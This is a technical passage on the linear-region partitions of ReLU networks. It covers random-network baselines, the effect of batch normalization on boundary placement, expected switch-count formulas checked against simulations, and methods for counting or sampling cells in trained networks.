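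Random networks have dead neurons too, and in narrow networks a whole layer can be off. Milkert and colleagues tested networks with five hidden layers of four neurons. With symmetric random weights and biases, each layer has a 1/16 chance of being entirely off at a given input, so the chance that at least one of the five is off there is 28%. Every later layer is then constant near that input and has no boundaries there. An average over these random networks mixes working networks with collapsed ones, so a trained network could beat the average just because it hasn't collapsed.

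A convolutional network should be compared against a random convolutional network. Convolutional networks apply a filter, a small set of weights, at every position in an image. A 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 image, without padding at the edges, produces 26 × 26 = 676 neurons with the same weights and bias. Their boundaries all lie at the same distance from the origin. Where two positions share no pixels, the boundaries are exactly perpendicular.

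Shared weights can also make boundaries coincide. Along a path from a black image to a white one through uniform greys, all 676 neurons that share a filter receive the same sum at each step, so if they switch, they switch together. In a fully connected random network with 676 neurons, the neurons would switch one at a time. Compared with that network, a trained convolutional network would appear to have learned to place hundreds of boundaries at one shade of grey, even though a convolutional network with random filters does the same. The random network used for comparison should therefore repeat its filters across the image, as the trained network does.

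### Batch normalization centres boundaries on the data

Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU. During training, the network processes inputs in small groups called batches. For each neuron, batch normalization subtracts the mean of the weighted sums over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β, which normally start at 1 and 0. After training, it uses running averages of the mean and variance from earlier batches instead of the current batch's values.

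The effect on the boundaries follows directly. Let h̄ be the average input to the layer over a batch, and let s be the standard deviation of w·h, with a small constant included to prevent division by zero. The average of w·h + b is w·h̄ + b, so subtracting it removes the original bias b altogether. The neuron switches where

w·h = w·h̄ − (β/γ)s.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, prove this in a form that also covers other activation functions. The boundary lies |β/γ|·s/‖w‖ away from a parallel one through the centre of the batch. When β is 0, as at the start of training, every boundary in the layer passes through the centre of the batch, whatever the weights, and the calculation does not use the labels.

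Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, had already derived the case with β at 0. They proved that subtracting the batch average minimizes each boundary's total squared distance from the batch, given its direction. They also compared zero biases, random biases and batch normalization in networks with random weights. For 50 points arranged in a star, the boundaries of an 11-layer network gathered around the star only with batch normalization. In a larger network, boundaries gathered around 100 photographs but not around 100 images of random noise with the same mean and variance.

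In the photograph experiment, the network's weights were random, and only the averages and standard deviations came from the photographs. Yet its boundaries were dense near real images and sparse near noise, a pattern that would look like strong evidence of learning if the network had been trained. Such a partition can still be useful. Balestriero and Baraniuk found that networks learned faster and reached better accuracy when they started with these statistics, even if the statistics then stayed frozen.

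Qi and colleagues also worked out when a boundary must pass near the data. If a box with equal sides is centred on the batch average and contains the whole batch, every boundary with |β/γ| below 1 cuts it, apart from a tiny correction. This holds wherever the data lie and whatever the original biases are. It isn't guaranteed without batch normalization, because for any weights some choice of biases leaves the box uncut.

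To measure the size of the effect in trained networks, they trained matched networks with and without batch normalization on sets of 200 two-dimensional points, using ten random seeds per setting. They then counted every cell in a window around the data.

| Data | Hidden layers | Cells without batch normalization | Cells with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles (nested rings) | 1 of 128 neurons | 2,238 | 6,552 |
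| Two Moons (interlocking crescents) | 1 of 128 neurons | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random Uniform (scattered points) | 1 of 128 neurons | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 of 128 neurons | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two Moons | 3 of 64 neurons | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random Uniform | 5 of 32 neurons | 2,617 | 38,255 |

In a single layer, each line that cuts the window and each crossing inside it adds one cell. With 128 neurons, batch normalization can add at most 128 cuts, which is less than 5% of the difference in each of the first three rows, so at least 95% of the extra cells come from additional crossings. Lines that pass close to the centre of the data tend to cross one another close to it.

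Counting all the cells is impractical with larger images, so Qi and colleagues measured how many boundaries cut boxes of different sizes around the average input to each layer. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. In all three hidden layers, at every box radius from 0.01 upwards, the share of boundaries that cut the box was at least as high with batch normalization as without it. The comparison is clearest in the first layer, where both networks receive the same inputs, because their internal signals may differ in scale in later layers.

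All these comparisons are between trained networks, so they measure the effect of batch normalization, not learning. But they show that if the trained network has batch normalization and its random counterpart does not, a several-fold difference in cell counts could be due to the architecture and be mistaken for an effect of learning.

### Building a fair counterpart for a normalized network

Giving the random network batch normalization layers is not enough, because they do practically nothing if the network is measured in evaluation mode right after it is created. In standard software, their running averages start at mean 0 and variance 1. Qi and colleagues got the same counts with and without batch normalization before the first training step. A plot that starts from such a network mixes the effect of the weights learning with the effect of the running averages adjusting to the data.

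The running averages can adjust slowly when there is little data. By default, PyTorch replaces a tenth of the running average with each new batch. With 200 points in batches of up to 64, one pass through the data gives four batches, after which about two thirds of the meaningless starting value remains. It takes 11 passes to bring this down to 1%. A calibrated counterpart avoids the problem by processing enough training data to set the averages while its weights stay frozen.

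Moment matching can also mislead when the trained network uses batch normalization. After training, batch normalization can be absorbed into ordinary weights and biases without changing the network's function. The new bias then contains the term −γ(w·h̄)/s, which keeps the boundary near the centre of the data for any w. Redrawing the weights and biases separately breaks this link between them and scatters the boundaries. The trained network would then look aligned with the data by comparison, although an untrained network with working batch normalization would be aligned too. Redrawing the weights before absorbing the normalization, and then recalculating the averages, avoids this problem.

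Other training choices can pull boundaries towards the data without using the labels. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) adds a penalty on large weighted sums to the usual training objective. Within a cell of the earlier layers, an input's distance from a neuron's boundary is the size of the neuron's weighted sum divided by the length of its effective weight vector, so smaller sums bring the boundary closer if that length stays the same. On 500 randomly placed points, the penalty increased the number of cells in both architectures tested, with and without batch normalization. A suitable comparison would be a network trained with the same penalty on shuffled labels, because an untrained network would not reproduce the pull towards the data.

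### A conclusion that reverses

The cell counts above illustrate how much the comparison depends on the choice of random network, although Qi and colleagues do not make this comparison. After training on Gaussian Quantiles, their batch-normalized network with 128 neurons had an average of 6,552 cells in the window. Suppose we want to know whether training increased the number of cells.

When the network's own starting checkpoint is properly calibrated, all 128 of its boundaries pass through the centre of the data, like the spokes of a wheel. They make 2 × 128 = 256 cells, so training appears to have multiplied the count by about 26.

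Now we give each neuron in that starting network a tiny random β. The lines shift slightly, so each of the 8,128 pairs now crosses at a different point. If the shifts are small enough, all these crossings lie inside the window, and the network has 1 + 128 + 8,128 = 8,257 cells. Compared with this network, training appears to have reduced the count by 21%. The two counterparts lead to opposite conclusions, even though their parameters can be as close as we like.

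A better counterpart would have random βs that place its boundaries about as far from the centre as the trained network's. Some nearly parallel lines would then cross outside the window, which extends one unit from the centre in each direction. By a rough calculation, lines in random directions would also make about 6,550 cells if their signed distances from the centre had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Random directions are enough to explain the trained network's count if its boundaries have a similar spread. If the spread is clearly different, how training arranged the lines may have affected the count.

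## Calculating how many boundaries a random network should have

We can always find out what a random network's partition looks like by simulating many such networks and counting. But we can calculate the average number of neuron switches along a segment with a formula instead. The formula also shows how much of that average comes from depth, weight size and the segment's location.

### Why the count grows with the number of neurons

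Take one neuron and a straight line through the input space, with t marking the position along the line. Let u(t) be the neuron's weighted sum before it adds its bias b, so that the neuron switches where u(t) = −b. Over a short stretch dt, u moves by |u′(t)|dt, and the neuron switches there if −b lies in the interval that u has just covered. If the bias has probability density p, the chance of this is p(−u(t))·|u′(t)|·dt. Adding up along the line gives

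expected switches = ∫ E[ |u′(t)| · p(−u(t)) ] dt,

where E is the average over everything random except b. Hanin and Rolnick proved a more general version, for any number of inputs and any piecewise linear activation function.

For example, if the biases are uniform between −1 and 1, then p is 1/2 in that range, and a neuron whose weighted sum changes at a rate of about 1 switches about once every two units. The formula does not include the number of pieces that earlier layers have made. Those layers may put a hundred bends into u, but a bend does not itself make the neuron switch. The number of switches depends on how far u moves up and down in total, and therefore on how steep it is.

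ReLU networks usually start with He scaling, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. A ReLU blocks half of the signal on average, and the factor of 2 makes up for this, so slopes stay about the same size from layer to layer. Hanin and Rolnick bound the average slope by C·exp(C·Σ1/nⱼ), where nⱼ is the width of hidden layer j and C depends only on the shape of the weight distribution. The sum is 0.05 for three layers of 64 neurons and 5 for fifty layers of 10, so the bound allows depth to have much effect only in networks that are deep and very narrow. Otherwise, the expected number of switches per unit length is at most a constant times the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick also prove a lower bound of the same form.

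Other piecewise linear networks behave similarly. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) shows that the expected density of regions along a path is at most a constant times the product of depth, width and the number of linear pieces in the activation function. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) shows that maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums, also typically have far fewer regions than the maximum.

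### Surface, distance and cells

With several inputs, the length of the neuron's gradient replaces |u′|, and the same argument gives the expected boundary area per unit volume, which also grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

A limit on boundary area also limits how close a typical input can be to a boundary. Suppose N neurons produce at most cN units of boundary area per unit volume. The inputs within a distance ε of a boundary then fill at most about 2εcN of each unit of volume. With ε = 1/(4cN), at least half of all inputs lie farther away than ε, so the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least 1/(8cN). Before training, the average distance multiplied by N was the same for every architecture Hanin and Rolnick tested. However, distances for single inputs varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor estimate of the distance for any one input.

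The number of cells is harder to predict, because it depends on how the boundaries cross as well as on how much boundary there is. In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the expected number of cells meeting a cube is at most

volume of the cube × (T·N)ᵈ / d!,

where d is the number of inputs, N is at least d, and T is a constant. A single hidden layer of N neurons makes about Nᵈ/d! cells in the whole input space when N is much larger than d, so the bound grows with N in the same way at any depth. It requires the following:

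- The weights have a joint probability density, and no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks.
- The biases have a density even when all the other parameters are known, which excludes biases of exactly zero.
- The gradients of the neurons' weighted sums have bounded moments at every input.
- The density of the biases is bounded.
- The cube is larger than some minimum size. Even the tiniest cube meets one cell, so the number of cells per unit volume has no upper limit as the cube shrinks.

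The proof bounds the number of cells by counting their corners. Every cell that meets the cube has a corner in it, where k boundaries cross on one of the cube's k-dimensional faces (the cube itself counts as the face with k = d). At most 2ᵏ cells share such a corner. The expected number of corners follows from applying the argument for switches to k biases at once. The term Nᵈ/d! comes from the C(N, d) ways to choose d neurons.

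Trained networks should fall below this bound whatever they have learned, because the bound is very loose. The counting steps in the proof alone multiply T by 16, which makes the bound about a trillion times larger for a network with ten inputs. The simpler estimate Nᵈ/d! has no proof for deep networks but is far more accurate. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, it gives 96²/2 = 4,608 cells, and Hanin and Rolnick's untrained networks had about that many. A single layer of 96 neurons would have exactly 4,657 cells.

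They also suggest that depth affects the spread of the count, even if it doesn't affect the average. The spread is zero for one hidden layer.

### The density of switches for Gaussian weights

To turn the integral for expected switches into a number, we need to know how the slopes and weighted sums are distributed. Özkan and Hirsch work this out for fully connected networks whose weights and biases are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. We begin with a single input t and use these symbols:

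- n_ℓ is the number of neurons in hidden layer ℓ.
- β_ℓ is the variance of the biases in layer ℓ.
- γ₁ is the variance of the first-layer weights. In later layers the weights have variance γ_ℓ/n_{ℓ−1}, so He scaling means γ_ℓ = 2.
- z(t) is a neuron's weighted sum with its bias included, so the neuron switches where z(t) = 0.

A first-layer neuron has z(t) = b + wt and switches exactly once, at t = −b/w. The ratio of two independent Gaussian variables has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, so the density of the switch's position is

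√(β₁γ₁) / (π(β₁ + γ₁t²)).

For a neuron in a later layer, the calculation has four steps.

Once we have drawn and fixed every weight and bias in the earlier layers, the previous layer's outputs hᵢ(t) are known piecewise linear functions of t. The new neuron adds them up with random Gaussian weights, so z(t) is Gaussian at every t. Within each cell of the earlier layers, z(t) is a straight line U + Vt with random intercept U and slope V.

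**Count the zeros.** The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of zeros of a random function on an interval as

∫ p_{z(t)}(0) · E[ |z′(t)| given z(t) = 0 ] dt,

where p_{z(t)}(0) is the probability density of z(t) at zero. The reasoning is the same as before: a zero lies in a short stretch if z is close to zero there, and a steeper line reaches zero from farther away. The standard formula assumes a smooth function, so Özkan and Hirsch apply it inside each cell, where z is straight, and add the results. This misses nothing, because z is exactly zero at the edge of a cell with probability zero as long as the biases are random.

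Let S be the variance of z(t), Q the variance of its slope and C the covariance of the two, all with the earlier layers fixed. The density of z(t) at zero is 1/√(2πS). Learning that z(t) = 0 reduces the variance of the slope from Q to Q − C²/S, and a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance v has an average absolute value of √(2v/π). Multiplying the two factors gives

(1/π) · √(Q/S − C²/S²)

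expected switches per unit length. This is exact for any width, but it depends on the particular earlier layers that we fixed.

**Each layer's variances and covariance follow from those of the layer before.** With the earlier layers fixed, S is β_ℓ plus γ_ℓ times the average of hᵢ² over the previous layer, Q is γ_ℓ times the average of the squared slopes hᵢ′², and C is γ_ℓ times the average of hᵢhᵢ′. In a wide layer, these averages are close to their expected values. Each neuron's sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the neuron is off with probability one half, and each expected value is half of the corresponding variance or covariance in the previous layer.

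In the first layer, S = β₁ + γ₁t², Q = γ₁ and C = γ₁t. Halving, multiplying by γ_ℓ and adding β_ℓ to S keeps this form, so in every layer S = A_ℓ + B_ℓt², Q = B_ℓ and C = B_ℓt, with A₁ = β₁, B₁ = γ₁ and

A_ℓ = β_ℓ + γ_ℓA_{ℓ−1}/2,  B_ℓ = γ_ℓB_{ℓ−1}/2.

A_ℓ is the variance of a neuron's weighted sum at t = 0, and B_ℓ is the variance of its slope.

**Substitute.** The expression under the square root becomes A_ℓB_ℓ/(A_ℓ + B_ℓt²)², so a neuron in layer ℓ has an expected

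ρ_ℓ(t) = √(A_ℓB_ℓ) / (π(A_ℓ + B_ℓt²))

switches per unit length at position t. Between t = a and t = b that makes

(1/π) · [arctan(b√(B_ℓ/A_ℓ)) − arctan(a√(B_ℓ/A_ℓ))]

switches per neuron. We multiply by n_ℓ and add the layers to get the expected switch count, and one more than this is the expected number of intervals.

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, had earlier derived the same density for He scaling from an infinitely wide network. In such a network, the weighted sums at two nearby inputs are Gaussian with a known correlation, cos θ. The two sums have opposite signs with probability θ/π, and letting the inputs approach each other gives the density. This argument suggests a formula for finite networks but does not prove it. Özkan and Hirsch start from finite networks and show that the error becomes negligible relative to the number of neurons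 as the layers widen.

The density is again a Cauchy curve, whose total area is 1. Over an infinite line, each neuron therefore switches once on average, whatever its layer and whatever the variances. Kogan and colleagues proved this for He scaling. The result explains why Hanin and Rolnick, counting regions along whole lines through the origin and a handwritten digit, found very nearly one region per neuron in every architecture before training, which their bounds had left unexplained. Random weights of any size would give a count near one per neuron along a whole line, so this count is a poor test for learning.

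The variances affect where the switches fall on the line only through the ratio B_ℓ/A_ℓ. With He scaling, one input and equal bias variances β, B_ℓ stays at 2 while A_ℓ grows as ℓβ. Switches in later layers therefore spread more widely around the origin.

The density also shows why upper bounds make poor predictions. Goujon and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron with Gaussian parameters has at most σ_w/(πσ_b) expected switches per unit length on any path, where σ_w and σ_b are the standard deviations of its weights and bias. This equals ρ₁ at the origin, where the density is highest. Hanin and Rolnick gave their biases a standard deviation of 0.001. With one input and He scaling, this gives 450 switches per unit length for each neuron at the origin, but only 0.0002 at t = 1. Because the bound has to hold everywhere, it is far too high to predict the number of switches on a segment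 that starts at t = 1.

### A worked case and its simulations

Let every β and γ be 1 and count switches between t = −1 and t = 1.

| Layer | A | B | Expected switches per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (2/π)·arctan(1) = 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | (2/π)·arctan(1/√3) = 1/3 |
| 3 | 7/4 | 1/4 | (2/π)·arctan(1/√7) ≈ 0.230 |

Two layers of 64 neurons should have 32 + 21.33 = 53.33 switches on average, and therefore 54.33 intervals. Özkan and Hirsch simulated 1,000 such networks and found an average of 53.92 intervals. They located every switch exactly by solving a linear equation in each cell, whereas checking points on a grid could have missed some. The ± figures below are standard errors of the averages.

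| Neurons per layer | Intervals, formula | Intervals, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33.00 | 33.08 ± 0.09 |
| 16, 16 | 14.33 | 14.16 ± 0.11 |
| 64, 64 | 54.33 | 53.92 ± 0.21 |
| 256, 256 | 214.33 | 213.79 ± 0.43 |
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 ± 0.36 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 ± 0.42 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69.06 | 68.72 ± 0.37 |
| 128, 128, 128 | 137.11 | 136.02 ± 0.50 |

The formula is exact for one layer. For deeper networks it seems to overestimate slightly, since every simulated average with two or three layers is below the prediction. The largest gap is 1.1 intervals out of 137, which is far too small to affect most comparisons with trained networks.

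Two of the rows are for networks with 192 neurons and the same layer widths in a different order. Putting 128 of the neurons in the first layer instead of the second raises the expected count by 14%, so a random counterpart needs the same widths in the same order as the trained network.

Later layers contribute less here because γ = 1 halves the slope variance at each layer. He scaling (γ = 2) removes most of this effect. With bias variance 0.1, the three layers then contribute 0.86, 0.81 and 0.76 switches per neuron on the same interval.

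We can also use the formula to calculate the effect of a change in weight size alone. In a single layer of 64 neurons with unit variances, 32 switches are expected between −1 and 1. If training only doubled the variance of the weights, the expected number would rise to 38.9, which would fully explain a 22% increase in a trained network. More generally, putting the variances of the trained weights and biases into the formula gives the expected count for a moment-matched network, provided the trained weights have a mean close to zero.

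### Segments between two data points

A network trained on real data usually has many inputs, but restricted to a straight segment it has only one, the position along the segment. Let x₀ and x₁ be the endpoints and v the unit vector from x₀ towards x₁. Let y be the point nearest the origin on the full line through them, and let s be the position along the line, measured from y in the direction of v. The endpoints are then at s₀ = x₀·v and s₁ = s₀ + ‖x₁ − x₀‖.

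At position s, the squared distance from the origin is ‖y‖² + s², so a neuron's weighted sum has variance A_ℓ + B_ℓ‖y‖² + B_ℓs². This has the same form as before, with A_ℓ′ = A_ℓ + B_ℓ‖y‖² in place of A_ℓ. Layer ℓ therefore contributes an expected

(n_ℓ/π) · [arctan(s₁√(B_ℓ/A_ℓ′)) − arctan(s₀√(B_ℓ/A_ℓ′))]

switches. Here B₁ is the variance of a single first-layer weight, which is 2/d under He scaling with d inputs.

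The difference in brackets is the angle between the two endpoint vectors after we add a coordinate equal to √(A_ℓ/B_ℓ) to each. The reason is simple for the first layer, where the extra coordinate stands for the bias and makes each neuron's boundary a hyperplane through the origin in a random direction. The probability that such a hyperplane separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180°.

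For a network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, He scaling and a bias variance of 0.1, A/B is 1.5 in the first layer and 3 in the second. Suppose two data points are each √30 from the origin, which is typical when each input has variance 1. If they are 90° apart as seen from the origin, the lengthened vectors have angles of 87.3° and 84.8° in the two layers, and the segment between the points crosses an expected 31.0 + 30.1 = 61.2 switches. If they are only 60° apart, the expected number is 41.0.

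The random part of the network responds mainly to the angle between two inputs. This explains why, in the untrained breast-cancer networks, segments between the classes crossed many more switches than segments between malignant cases. Averaged over layers and segments, the predicted counts correspond to angles of about 100° between the classes and 66° between malignant cases. The angle between the classes is larger because standardizing moved the origin to the centre of the data, and the two classes tend to lie on different sides of it.

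Özkan and Hirsch checked the formula on wider and deeper untrained networks with the same data. For two layers of 128 neurons, it predicted 91.8 switches between benign cases, and they measured 90.7 ± 3.1. For three layers of 64, it predicted 104.2 switches between the classes, and they measured 103.0 ± 4.0. The predictions were close even though the theorem assumes layers much wider than the number of inputs, and 64 neurons is only about twice the 30 inputs.

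### Boundary surface in several dimensions

A segment samples the partition along one line. To predict how much boundary lies in a region, Özkan and Hirsch repeat the derivation with the gradient of z in place of its slope. At a point x, each neuron in layer ℓ has an expected boundary area per unit volume of

E‖g‖ / √(2π(A_ℓ + B_ℓ‖x‖²)),

where g is a random Gaussian vector for the gradient of z, given that z(x) = 0. It has variance B_ℓ in each of the d − 1 directions at right angles to x, and a smaller variance, A_ℓB_ℓ/(A_ℓ + B_ℓ‖x‖²), in the direction of x itself. The gradient therefore tends to point across the line from the origin to x, especially far out, which means that the boundaries there tend to run outwards.

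The expected number of boundaries that cut a small ball of radius r is the area per unit volume times 2r, because a nearly flat boundary cuts the ball if it passes within r of the centre. The formula can therefore also serve as a baseline for the number of boundaries close to a data point.

To test it, Özkan and Hirsch measured the boundaries inside a ball of radius 1 with all variances equal to 1. A grid fine enough to resolve a surface becomes impractical beyond two dimensions, so they used Crofton's formula, which gives a surface's area from the average number of times random lines cross it. They first tried the method on spheres of known area and then on 40 random networks for each architecture, with 300 random lines through each network.

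| Inputs | Neurons per layer | Boundary, formula | Boundary, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 76.68 | 76.22 ± 1.18 |
| 2 | 32, 32 | 64.34 | 61.23 ± 1.16 |
| 3 | 32, 32 | 107.83 | 108.30 ± 1.84 |
| 5 | 24, 24, 24 | 171.86 | 167.43 ± 3.35 |

The second row matches the prediction least well of the nine architectures tested, with the simulated boundary 5% below the prediction. In the first row, each neuron has about 1.2 units of boundary inside a disc with a diameter of 2.

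With two or more inputs, the expected amount of boundary over the whole space is infinite, so any comparison has to use a bounded region. The amount of boundary in a region does not determine the number of cells. Ten parallel lines close to the centre of a disc divide it into 11 cells, while ten lines of nearly the same total length divide it into 56 if each pair crosses at a different point inside the disc.

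### What still needs simulation

The formulas assume fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, Gaussian weights with mean zero, and random biases in every layer. PyTorch's default weights are uniform, so even the first-layer formula is only approximate for them. Batch normalization places boundaries according to the data, which A and B do not describe. Özkan and Hirsch also leave out convolutional networks because of their shared filters. The formulas also do not apply to starting weights designed to produce many regions, such as those of Milkert and colleagues.

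Even where every assumption holds, the formulas give only averages. To judge whether a trained network is unusual, we also need to know how much the number of boundaries varies between random networks. This is easy to calculate for one layer. On the interval from −1 to 1 with unit variances, each of 64 neurons switches with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the number of boundaries has a standard deviation of √(64/4) = 4.

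In deeper networks, the spread is larger than this reasoning suggests. The standard errors in the simulations imply a standard deviation of about 6.6 intervals for two layers of 64 neurons and 9.1 for three layers. If every neuron switched at most once and independently, the standard deviations would be about 5.5 and 6.4. Neurons in a later layer all receive the same signals from earlier layers, so their switch counts tend to rise and fall together. This is consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion that the effect of depth appears in the spread, although they were discussing the total number of cells.

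If a trained network with two layers of 64 neurons had 65 intervals, that would be 20% more than the expected 54.33, but a random network could easily have that many. Averaging over many segments removes only some of this variation, because segments in the same network cross the same boundaries. In the breast-cancer study, the average count between malignant cases still had a standard deviation of 3.3, with a mean of 46.5, across the 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. A significance test therefore needs to compare the trained network with a set of simulated networks measured on the same segments.

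## Measuring the partition of a trained network

Training makes a network's weights depend on one another and on the data, so the formulas for random weights no longer describe its partition, and we have to measure it instead. Counting every cell is rarely possible, so most usable methods examine only a small part of the partition, such as the cells along a line, on a plane or near a point.

### Why counting every cell is out of reach

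Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting a ReLU network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. This makes the task at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no algorithm can count the regions exactly for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

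The formula R(n, d) gives the number of cells for one hidden layer immediately, but it requires general position, which the hard cases do not have. One family of hard cases is built from graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. The network has one input for each point and one neuron for each edge, and the neuron for the edge between u and v is max{0, x_u − x_v}. An activation pattern then gives every edge a direction, towards the end with the larger input. The directions cannot form a closed loop, because the inputs cannot keep increasing all the way round. The number of cells therefore equals the number of loop-free ways to direct the edges, which is known to be #P-hard to count. For a triangle, two of the eight ways to direct the edges form a loop, so the network has six cells. Almost any small change to its weights would produce general position and eight cells.

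The total is therefore easy to calculate for almost all one-layer networks, but deeper networks have no such formula. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the output function has more than one linear region is NP-hard. The proof converts a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere unless some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

Approximate counting is no easier in the worst case. For networks with d inputs and three or more hidden layers, guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of 2ᵈ of the true number of regions is NP-hard. This result applies to regions of the output function, not to cells with distinct activation patterns. For one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonably close estimate.

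Any region count also needs a stated definition of "region". Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature, and one of their small example networks has from three to eight regions depending on which one is used.

These hardness results all concern worst-case weights, so a fast method for trained networks might still exist. In practice, the main obstacle is the number of cells.

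### Following a line

The cheapest exact method follows a straight segment between two inputs. With t as the position along the segment, we can find every switch one layer at a time:

1. Write each first-layer neuron's weighted sum as a + ct. The neuron switches at t = −a/c if that position is on the segment.
2. Cut the segment at these switches. On each piece, every first-layer output is a straight-line function of t.
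3. Each second-layer neuron's sum is then also a straight line on each piece. Solve for its zero, and keep the solution if it lies inside the piece.
4. Cut the pieces at the new switches and repeat for the next layer.

We can try this on the small network with three first-layer neurons and a hexagonal boundary, following the segment from (−2, 0.5) to (3, 0.5). Neuron 1 switches at x = 0 and neuron 3 at x = 0.5, while neuron 2 stays off. On the left piece, neuron 4's sum is −x − 1, which is zero at x = −1. On the middle piece it is −1 throughout. On the right piece it is x − 1.5, which is zero at x = 1.5. The segment therefore has four switches, two of them by neuron 4.

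Comparing the activation patterns at the two ends would be quicker, but it finds only two differences, because neuron 4 is on at both ends. Gaines and Bi criticise this measure, the Hamming distance, for the same reason. Sampling the segment at regular intervals reduces the problem but still misses any neuron that switches off and on again between neighbouring samples.

For each piece, the program computes only the values and slopes of the neurons' sums, so tracing a segment with 60 switches takes little more computation than running the network on a hundred inputs. The main errors are numerical. The program can miss a switch or count it twice if two switches are closer together than the rounding error, or if one falls at the edge of a piece. Tracing a line also doesn't directly measure the shapes of cells.

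### Enumerating cells

To study whole cells, Gaines and Bi use breadth-first search, which visits a cell's neighbours before moving further out:

1. Run the network on any input and record the activation pattern.
2. Multiply out the layers for that pattern to get one linear inequality on the input for each neuron.
3. For each neuron, relax its inequality slightly and solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find how far a point can go in that direction while satisfying the other inequalities. If the point can pass the original limit, the neuron's boundary forms a facet of the cell.
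4. For each facet, flip that neuron's state to get the pattern of the neighbouring cell, and add the pattern to the queue if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2, until the queue is empty.

The search solves one linear program per neuron for every cell. For a network with 128 neurons that predicted Californian house prices, Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million cells, or about a billion linear programs. Stopping early also biases the sample towards cells only a few crossings from the starting cell. They then took a sample of 10,000 training points and added the cells containing them. These cells are likely to be larger than typical cells.

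In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) divided the work among 99 processors. Their program checks which first-layer patterns occur within the allowed range of pixel values, then subdivides each first-layer cell separately. In one network with two layers of 15 neurons, each of the 2¹⁵ first-layer patterns took 43 seconds on average, which is about 16 days in total on one processor or four hours on 99.

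The running time grew in proportion to the number of cells, and adding two neurons per layer multiplied both by about ten. The largest networks had over 100 million cells. If the same growth continued, a network with two layers of 64 neurons would have around 10³² cells, so faster computers alone will not make full enumeration practical.

### Drawing a slice

A two-dimensional slice shows the shapes of cells as well as the positions of boundaries. Three data points define a plane, and within it the network has only two inputs. We start with a polygon in this plane and cut it along the first-layer neurons' lines. The second-layer neurons have straight boundaries inside each resulting polygon, so we cut again, and repeat this for each later layer. SplineCam, a program that Humayun and colleagues used, computes such slices exactly. The amount of computation depends on the number of polygons,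 which can still be large.

A single slice may not represent the whole partition. Humayun and colleagues drew four slices of equal area through one network at the same training step. Two near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, had 123,156 and 88,362 cells, while two farther away had 33,273 and 32,018. If we sliced a network in one place before training and in another afterwards, we could mistake a nearly fourfold difference between locations for an effect of training. We should therefore choose many sets of three points in advance and slice every network along the planes they define.

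Another common shortcut is to evaluate the network on a grid and count the distinct activation patterns. A 300 × 300 grid has 90,000 points, so it cannot sample all 123,156 cells of the densest slice. The count also understates differences between slices. If every cell in a slice were the same size, 90,000 random points would land in about 64,000 different cells in the densest slice and 30,000 in the sparsest, so a true ratio of 3.8 would be measured as 2.1. Unequal cells make the problem worse, because the points miss more of the small ones.

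A coarse grid could miss a large increase in the number of cells during training, especially if the new cells were small. Increasing the number of grid points until the cell count stops changing reveals this error.

### Counting boundaries around a point

With many inputs, Humayun and colleagues estimate local complexity from a small cross-polytope, the shape whose corners lie at equal distances in both directions along a set of perpendicular axes. The procedure is:

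1. Choose a point x, a radius r and P random perpendicular directions.
2. Place two corners on each axis, at distance r on either side of x. Their usual choice of P = 25 gives 50 corners.
3. Run the corners through the first layer and count the neurons whose weighted sums are positive at some corners and negative at others.
4. Pass the corners' outputs to the next layer, count again, and add up the layers.

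This is fast even in large networks. Measuring 1,000 images in a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, took about 28 seconds on one graphics processor.

In the first layer, the count is exact for the chosen cross-polytope, because a flat boundary cuts the shape only if it separates some of the corners. But the method usually detects boundaries only at distances much smaller than the radius r. With 784 inputs, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so moving a distance r along it gets only about r/28 closer to the boundary on average. The best of 25 directions typically gets about 2.2r/28 closer. With r = 0.005, the method usually detects a boundary only if it is within about 0.0004 of the point. Using 200 directions increases this distance to only about 0.0005, which helps to explain why Humayun and colleagues found that the count levels off as P grows. For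 the same r, the detection distance shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

In later layers, the method treats the neighbourhood as the convex hull of the corners' outputs. This is correct if no boundary from an earlier layer passes through the neighbourhood. Otherwise, the earlier layers bend the neighbourhood, and the method can miss a neuron that switches inside it but has the same state at every corner.

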